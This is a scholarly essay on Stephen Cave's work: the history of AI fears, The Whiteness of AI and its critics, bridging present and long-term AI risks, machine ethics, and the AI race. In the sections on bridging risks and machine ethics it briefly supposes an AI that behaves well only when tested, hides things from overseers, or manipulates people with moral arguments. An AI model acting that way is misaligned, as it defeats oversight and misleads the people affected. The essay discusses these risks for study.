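As with Dihal's account of robot uprisings, knowing where the fear came from doesn't settle whether it is justified. In the 2020 paper, Cave says only that the history makes the fear "easier to understand", not that it is unfounded. In the 2019 lecture, he said that doomsday views come "in part" from how people understand intelligence. He goes further in the abstract of a talk for Science of Intelligence, a Berlin research group, arguing that the history "is distorting the current debate" and listing this fear among his examples. The history of a word can't show that the fear is a distortion, because it gives no estimate of the danger.

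Cave's history even gives some reason to worry. Europeans with better weapons conquered people without them, regardless of what either side thought about Aristotle. The fear was also common among the British public in the *Scary Robots* survey, so it is not confined to an elite.

### "Artificial" and "natural"

Cave and Dihal have since written a short open-access book on AI's origin myths for Cambridge University Press. They examine both the word "artificial" and the word "intelligence" in it. The podcast's page confuses this book with *Imagining AI*, which Dihal lists under Oxford University Press in *Publications*.

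"Artificial" comes from the Latin *ars*, meaning craft, and Cave says in the interview that people used to speak of "the arts" where they now say "technology". Christians believed that humanity had lost paradise, and Francis Bacon argued that science and the arts could recreate it on earth. Colonists took this hope abroad. They claimed that nobody had properly cultivated the land they found and that their superior arts gave them a right to it. Cave relies here on the philosopher Val Plumwood, who argued that Western thought links a series of opposites, including civilised and savage, reason and emotion, and male and female. People have treated one side of each pair as superior, and Cave puts the artificial on that side.

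This helps explain why people expect so much good from AI, which the history of intelligence testing doesn't explain very well. But the opposites don't correspond as consistently as Cave suggests. Aristotle called slavery natural in order to defend it, and shoppers today pay extra for food with no artificial ingredients.

### *The Whiteness of AI*

In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) ask why people so often picture intelligent machines as White. (They use "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour.) Their explanation depends on the sociologist Joe Feagin's concept of the White racial frame, a set of stereotypes, images and assumptions. As they apply it, the frame attributes intelligence, professionalism and power to White people.

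People assign races to machines. Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of the humanoid robot Nao to match the skin of White and Black people, then asked participants what race it was. Between 53% and 70% named the matching race, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". Racial prejudice seems to extend to machines too. Strait and colleagues studied online comments on videos of three female androids and found more than twice as many dehumanising comments about the Black and East Asian ones as about the White one. In a video game whose players must shoot only armed targets, people showed a bias against robots coloured Black similar to that against Black men.

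Cave and Dihal then give four kinds of evidence that White is the usual choice:

- *Humanoid robots.* Engineers build most of the main research robots in white materials. Sophia, a famous robot from Hanson Robotics, has the face of a White woman.
- *Chatbots and voice assistants.* These mostly use standard White middle-class English. A former Apple employee recalled asking why his team was leaving African American English out of its work on Siri. His boss replied that Apple products were for the premium market.
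- *Stock images.* Cave and Dihal ran two Google image searches in April 2020. The humanoid machines in the results were mostly white, White or both.
- *Film and television.* White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop and Ava in *Ex Machina*, and a White actor voices HAL. Bender, the one Hispanic robot that Cave and Dihal name, also has a White voice actor.

The simplest explanation for portraying AI as White is that White designers and film-makers treat their own race as the default. Cave and Dihal think this is only part of the explanation, because the same industries have often given aliens other races. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype, and critics have called Jar Jar Binks in *Star Wars* a caricature of a West Indian. This clever comparison shows that White creators don't make every imaginary being White.

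Cave and Dihal think that creators make machines White because of what they expect AI to do. Within the White racial frame, the abilities to think about anything, work as a doctor or defeat humanity are associated with White people. But Western stereotypes also present East Asians as unusually good at mathematics and technology. If perceived intelligence alone explained the machines' race, one would expect more East Asian AI characters in Western films. Cave and Dihal could answer that, within this frame, people see only White intelligence as general.

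They also suggest that White machines let White people imagine a life of leisure without the people of colour who now do much of the cleaning and caring. This is much harder to support. Jennifer Rhee, whom they cite, found that advertisements for household robots tend to show White families, but advertisers would do the same if they were only trying to show their most likely buyers.

Cave and Dihal predict three harms from these images. The images could strengthen the association between White people and intelligence, and so influence who applies for jobs in AI and who gets them. They could also lead people to rank machines above people of colour. Dihal told the University of Cambridge that people already trust AI to make decisions, and that if they see the system as White, this could be dangerous for people who aren't. Finally, the images could focus public debate on risks to White middle-class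 men. Cave and Dihal say these effects need further investigation, and none of the experiments they cite measures whether pictures of robots affect hiring.

### Critics and replies

In *The White of the AI* (Quillette, 2021), a co-author of a book on AI and robotics complains that Cave and Dihal show only 39 images. Several pictures from the second search show the same robot, leaving fewer than ten different ones. The writer adds that plastic is naturally white, and that a white robot suggests race little more than a white bathtub does.

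Some of the attack is careless. The writer ignores the experiments and accuses Cave and Dihal of leaving out *Westworld*, though they mention its mixed cast. But the experiments don't fully refute the point about plastic, because Bartneck and colleagues coloured their robot like human skin and wrote only that white research robots are "presumably White". Plain white robots are weak evidence, and Sophia and the film characters are better evidence.

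The writer also points out that millions of people who aren't White work in AI, many of them in India and China. This is a good objection to Cave and Dihal's warning about a "racially homogenous workforce", although a field with many Indian and Chinese engineers can still have very few Black ones.

Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, agrees with most of the argument but thinks it neglects gender. Her best point is that engineers don't simply make machines in their own image, since Siri, Alexa and Sophia resemble an idealised wife, daughter or secretary, while the robots in stock images are mostly male and deep in thought. Park adds that White machines in films can be childlike, forgetful or stupid, so they don't all represent superior intelligence. She also doubts that more diverse casting would help much, because Bender would still be a stereotype of a Mexican if a Mexican actor voiced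 him.

In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal (2021) accept that White machines vary, but reply that only White machines are allowed to vary. A White character can be a genius, a thug or a fool without standing for all White people, while film-makers mostly confine characters of colour to a few stereotyped roles. This answers Park but makes the theory harder to test, because both clever and stupid White robots now fit it.

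They then discuss a dilemma from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Designers who keep making robots White repeat the old association between Whiteness and intelligence, but making servant robots Black or Asian repeats an older one between race and servitude. Designers could avoid humanlike machines, but people often trust those more. In one study, chatbot users felt closer to an avatar of their own race, and the effect was especially strong for Black participants. Cave and Dihal see more promise in stories that openly attack the stereotypes, as *Westworld* does when Maeve leads the androids' liberation, and in powerful AI characters of colour, such as the android soldier Anthony Mackie plays in *Outside the Wire*.

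Cave and Dihal discuss *Ex Machina* more closely than any other film, but it is an awkward example. According to a 2022 objection, its cast is far more mixed than *The Whiteness of AI* suggests. Oscar Isaac, who plays the inventor Nathan, is Hispanic, and only about half of Nathan's androids are White. Ava completes her own body with skin from an android played by a Mongolian actress. The 2021 reply had already answered part of this objection by describing a racial hierarchy among the androids. Ava is eloquent and escapes, the Japanese-looking Kyoko cannot speak, and the Black android Jasmine has no head. But the reply leaves out the android played by the Mongolian actress, which demands its freedom and smashes its own arms against the glass. Cave's group has counted the AI scientists in films, and a similar count of the roles given to White and non-White machines would be a better test than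 any single film.

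## Connecting AI's present harms with its long-term risks

Cave thinks fear of superintelligence comes partly from old ideas about who should rule, but he now also takes AI's long-term dangers seriously. In *AI vs IQ*, he reviews a book of responses to David Chalmers's 2010 article on the "technological singularity", the idea that machines will soon become so intelligent that human history enters a phase nobody can foresee. Cave writes that he used to be sceptical of the idea. He disliked the quasi-religious awe around it, and thought people were projecting old fantasies of heaven and immortality onto computers.

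According to the argument for the singularity, engineers keep designing more capable machines and may one day build one that is better at designing machines than they are. Because that machine could work without sleep and run many copies of itself at once, it might produce a still better designer within years, or even hours. The machine that eventually results might care about people no more than people care about earthworms. Cave came to think there was good reason to take this argument seriously, though one could still reject its premises. He points out that people dreamed of flying for thousands of years and now can. This shows only that an old fantasy can come true, and many have not.

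Cave's public warnings have mostly been about what AI does to societies. In March 2017, he told Armstrong that killer robots didn't keep him awake. He was more worried about a future in which people have everything their bodies need but no meaningful work, and escape into virtual reality. He also said the technology is risky long before it can manipulate anyone. By November 2023, he was warning that new technology could bring war and the collapse of democracy.

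### The two camps

When Cave began writing about AI, few researchers combined the study of its present harms with the study of its long-term risks. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides presentists and futurists. Kate Crawford spoke for many presentists in 2016 when she called worry about the singularity "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". One of her examples was software that rated Black defendants in the United States as more dangerous, which led to harsher sentences. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

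Many futurists start from the principle that all lives count equally, including those of people not yet born. There could be far more future people than present ones, so even a small chance that AI ends civilisation matters enormously. Baum notes the irony that belief in equality, which leads people to oppose racial bias, also leads some futurists to treat that bias as a minor issue.

### What each side could gain

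Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that the divide between these concerns is a mistake. They think futurists should care about present work because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect what happens later. Presentists, in turn, could use futurists' forecasts and contingency planning.

Opaque systems are a good example. Suppose a bank's algorithm refuses a woman a loan and nobody can explain why. A fairness researcher wants to know whether the algorithm used her postcode as a stand-in for her race. A safety researcher wants to know whether a much more capable system that behaves well in tests would still do so when nobody is testing it. Both need to know what happens inside a model. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that ethics researchers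 call this transparency, while safety researchers call it interpretability.

Present choices could affect AI's long-term risks. If funders pay only for methods that explain simple scoring systems, safety researchers may have no methods that work on larger models. If a regulator makes banks explain refusals, it will need inspectors and legal powers, which it could later use on more dangerous systems. Forecasts help the regulator too. If it expects banks to replace their scoring systems with general-purpose AI within five years, it can avoid writing a rule that only makes sense for the old systems.

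But the two researchers don't need quite the same thing. The woman may be satisfied with the main reasons for the refusal and a chance to appeal, while the safety researcher may have to catch a system that is hiding something. A method that works for the bank could easily fail to catch such a system. Even if some of the work overlaps, a funder still has to decide how much to spend on the parts that don't.

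### Other ways to settle the dispute

Baum had already proposed a different division, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who are societalists could encourage AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, and support technical research and policies that make any AI more beneficial. He thinks they should often talk about near-term AI, because more researchers and politicians are interested in it than in long-term AI. He accepts that societalists would still disagree about which effects matter most.

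Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object to the terms themselves. They think that "near-term" and "long-term" mix four separate questions:

- *Capabilities.* Is the research about today's AI or much more advanced AI?
- *Impacts.* Is it about effects now or far in the future?
- *Certainty.* How well do people understand the problem?
- *Extremity.* Does the researcher give priority to the largest harms?

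Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh define near-term problems as immediate and long-term ones as less certain, which mixes timing with certainty. A problem can also be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, today's algorithms could cause inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that both camps neglect such cases. The terms also lead to bad arguments. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey to show that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon, but Nick Bostrom's case for worrying about it didn't depend on it being close.

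Most of the bridging argument still holds despite this objection. If anything, there are more connections, because many problems fall between the two camps. But the objection suggests that describing the connection as a bridge can make people think there are only two sides.

Stix and Maas borrow a principle from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. One person might want audits of algorithms to catch discrimination, and another to catch dangerous capabilities. They can campaign together without agreeing about superintelligence. The alliance works only while both sides want the same rule, and if a government has time for only one bill, they may have to choose whose concern it addresses.

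In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend ordinary risk management. They wrote the paper after two public warnings in 2023 had angered many AI ethicists. One was an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the other was a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Sætra and Danaher plot every risk on one chart by likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, extinction is unlikely but would be catastrophic, while discrimination is almost certain but does less damage overall. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. They compare AI with a chemical company, which must prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which it can't burn as much carbon.

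The comparison makes sense, but a chemical company has records of past spills, and nobody has comparable records for extinction. The two camps would probably argue about where to put extinction on the chart. Some critics would refuse to draw the chart. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who worry about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link the ideas behind that worry to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher admit that a risk chart is unlikely to persuade someone who holds this view.

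### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The two sets of problems are now much closer together in time. By 2026, general-purpose AI systems could do work that many people in 2019 would have considered a distant prospect. The same model could give one user a biased answer and complete a long programming job for another without supervision. Ng's comparison with Mars no longer works for highly capable AI, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were right that the subjects would be hard to keep apart.

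The dispute over whether to prioritise AI's present harms or its long-term risks has continued. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* takes broad support for the AI pause proposed in 2023 as a sign that safety and ethics researchers share some ground, although several leading ethicists attacked the letter proposing it. It also describes the "distraction argument", that work on existential risk takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into safety research. AlgorithmWatch objects that treating superintelligence as inevitable pushes aside democratic governance, environmental limits and the accountability of companies. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly criticises governments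 for setting up taskforces on frontier AI while protections for workers fall behind.

Showing that two problems are connected doesn't answer an argument about a limited budget. But the two problems don't always draw on the same budget. Open Philanthropy concentrated on global catastrophes, so without AI safety it might well have spent the money on pandemics rather than on biased algorithms. Lawmakers' attention is a better example of something the camps compete for.

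Warnings about extinction can also help critics of the industry. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (October 2026) pointed out that AI companies were warning of existential risks from their own products. They argued that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should therefore demand more than promises of economic growth.

### Machines that reason about ethics

Machine ethics, the project of building machines that can reason or act ethically, raises present and long-term problems together. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2018), Cave, Nyrup and colleagues distinguish a machine that behaves acceptably from one that works out what is acceptable. A cash machine that doesn't cheat its users behaves acceptably without any moral reasoning. A factory system that must stop whenever a person walks in doesn't need moral reasoning either, though detecting the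 person may be hard.

A healthcare robot is different. It may have to decide whether reminding a patient to take her medicine again is good care or disrespects her wish to be left alone. Nobody can write a complete rule for this or list every situation in advance, so there is some reason to give the robot a capacity for ethical reasoning. Cave and his colleagues think the possible benefits justify trying, but they identify four kinds of risk:

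- *Failure and corruption.* A machine can reason well from false information and still do harm. A small mistake in the software of a self-driving car would recur in every car that uses it. Hackers could also corrupt a machine, which might then use its skill at moral explanation to talk people into accepting something wrong.
- *Loss of other values.* Some philosophers think that every possible action has a place in a single ranking from best to worst. Others think that some values, such as health and freedom, can't always be compared. If the second group is right, a machine used all over the world could impose one answer where several were reasonable.
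- *Artificial moral patients.* A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally. If engineers built a machine with real desires, people might owe it something.
- *Weaker human agency.* People who leave moral decisions to machines may become worse at making them, much as Cave feared that doctors might forget medicine.

The risk of failure already applies to simple machines, while the risk of creating moral patients depends on what future machines are like. Manipulation looks more pressing than it did in 2018, because chatbots can now write a fluent moral case for almost anything. Cave and colleagues had said a machine's explanations should reflect, at least to some degree, how it actually reached its decision. Checking whether they do requires the same kind of access to a model's workings as checking the bank's refusal.

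### From principles to practical choices

In 2019 Cave, Whittlestone, Nyrup and two other Cambridge colleagues published *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, a research plan for the Nuffield Foundation, which was setting up the Ada Lovelace Institute to study data and AI. Companies and governments had written many ethical codes by then. Whittlestone and colleagues observe that almost everyone agrees on values such as fairness, but not on what they mean or what to do when they conflict. They ask researchers to clarify the terms, study the conflicts and collect better evidence about what AI can do and what different groups of people want.

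Whittlestone and her colleagues name four main conflicts: accuracy against fair treatment, personalised services against solidarity, efficient services against privacy, and convenience against dignity. Suppose a screening program finds more cancers overall than the old method but does worse for one ethnic group. A hospital deciding whether to use it should first find out whether the choice is unavoidable, because better data on that group might remove the problem. The hospital can't make this decision just by consulting a list of principles that includes both accuracy and fairness. They also want researchers to look for uses of AI that bring benefits now but damage important values later, which puts the bridging argument into practice.

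In a 2021 *BMJ* article, Cave and several colleagues applied similar ideas to covid-19. Health services were under pressure to introduce AI quickly, for instance to track the virus or decide who should get scarce treatment. Cave and his colleagues argued that health services should consider privacy, fairness and autonomy from the start, even in an emergency.

Cave has also argued that AI must be democratised to avoid a Kafkaesque future. In Kafka's *The Trial*, a court prosecutes a man without telling him the charge, and an opaque algorithm can put people in a similar position. He had told Armstrong that decisions about AI shouldn't be left to Silicon Valley billionaires. The Nuffield plan gives some idea of what democratising AI might involve. Researchers would ask people, especially those in marginalised groups, what explanations they want when an algorithm makes an important decision about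 them, and inclusive institutions would settle the trade-offs. This is a sensible start, but asking for people's opinions doesn't give them power, and they would also need a right to appeal against the decisions.

### The AI race

Cave's work on the AI race most directly connects present choices to long-term danger. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines both talk of a race and the possibility of a real one. Talk alone can do harm, because a government that believes it is in a race may reject regulation or cooperation even if its rival isn't racing. In a real race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict rises.

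In his slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) asks whether the first to build AI with general human-level abilities could gain a lead that nobody else could ever overcome. Even a perfectly safe system would then be a problem, because its owner could have power over everyone else. He suggests planning for a joint international project and an agreement to share the benefits worldwide. The 2018 paper also calls on researchers to help, partly by describing AI development in ways that encourage collaboration.

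Governments may still think they have no choice but to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out their reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country can gain a lead by racing if its rival holds back, and must race to avoid falling behind if its rival races. So both race, although both would prefer that neither did. The paper disputes the assumptions behind this reasoning, arguing that racing makes disaster more likely, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and that racing encourages the rival to race. If the danger is great enough, each country would do better to hold back as long as the other does too. They would then need a way to trust each other or check that both are holding back.

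The rivalry between the United States and China has made this urgent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. It also suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

China may not be running the AI race that Americans describe. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based partly on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that China's main AI plan doesn't mention superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. Its new five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously. But published plans may leave things out, and the heads of several Chinese companies do want to build such systems. The competition over chips and infrastructure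 is also real. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes states and companies using many policies to keep their advantage and shut out competitors.

The Transformer article also gives the best evidence in this literature that stories about AI can be used in politics. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Lobbyists clearly expected the story to work, though this doesn't prove that it changed the result.

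Contributors to a collection from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) warn that talk of an AI race could create one. In one possible example, reported by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025 noted that the new American AI plan began by announcing a race for global dominance. The participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.
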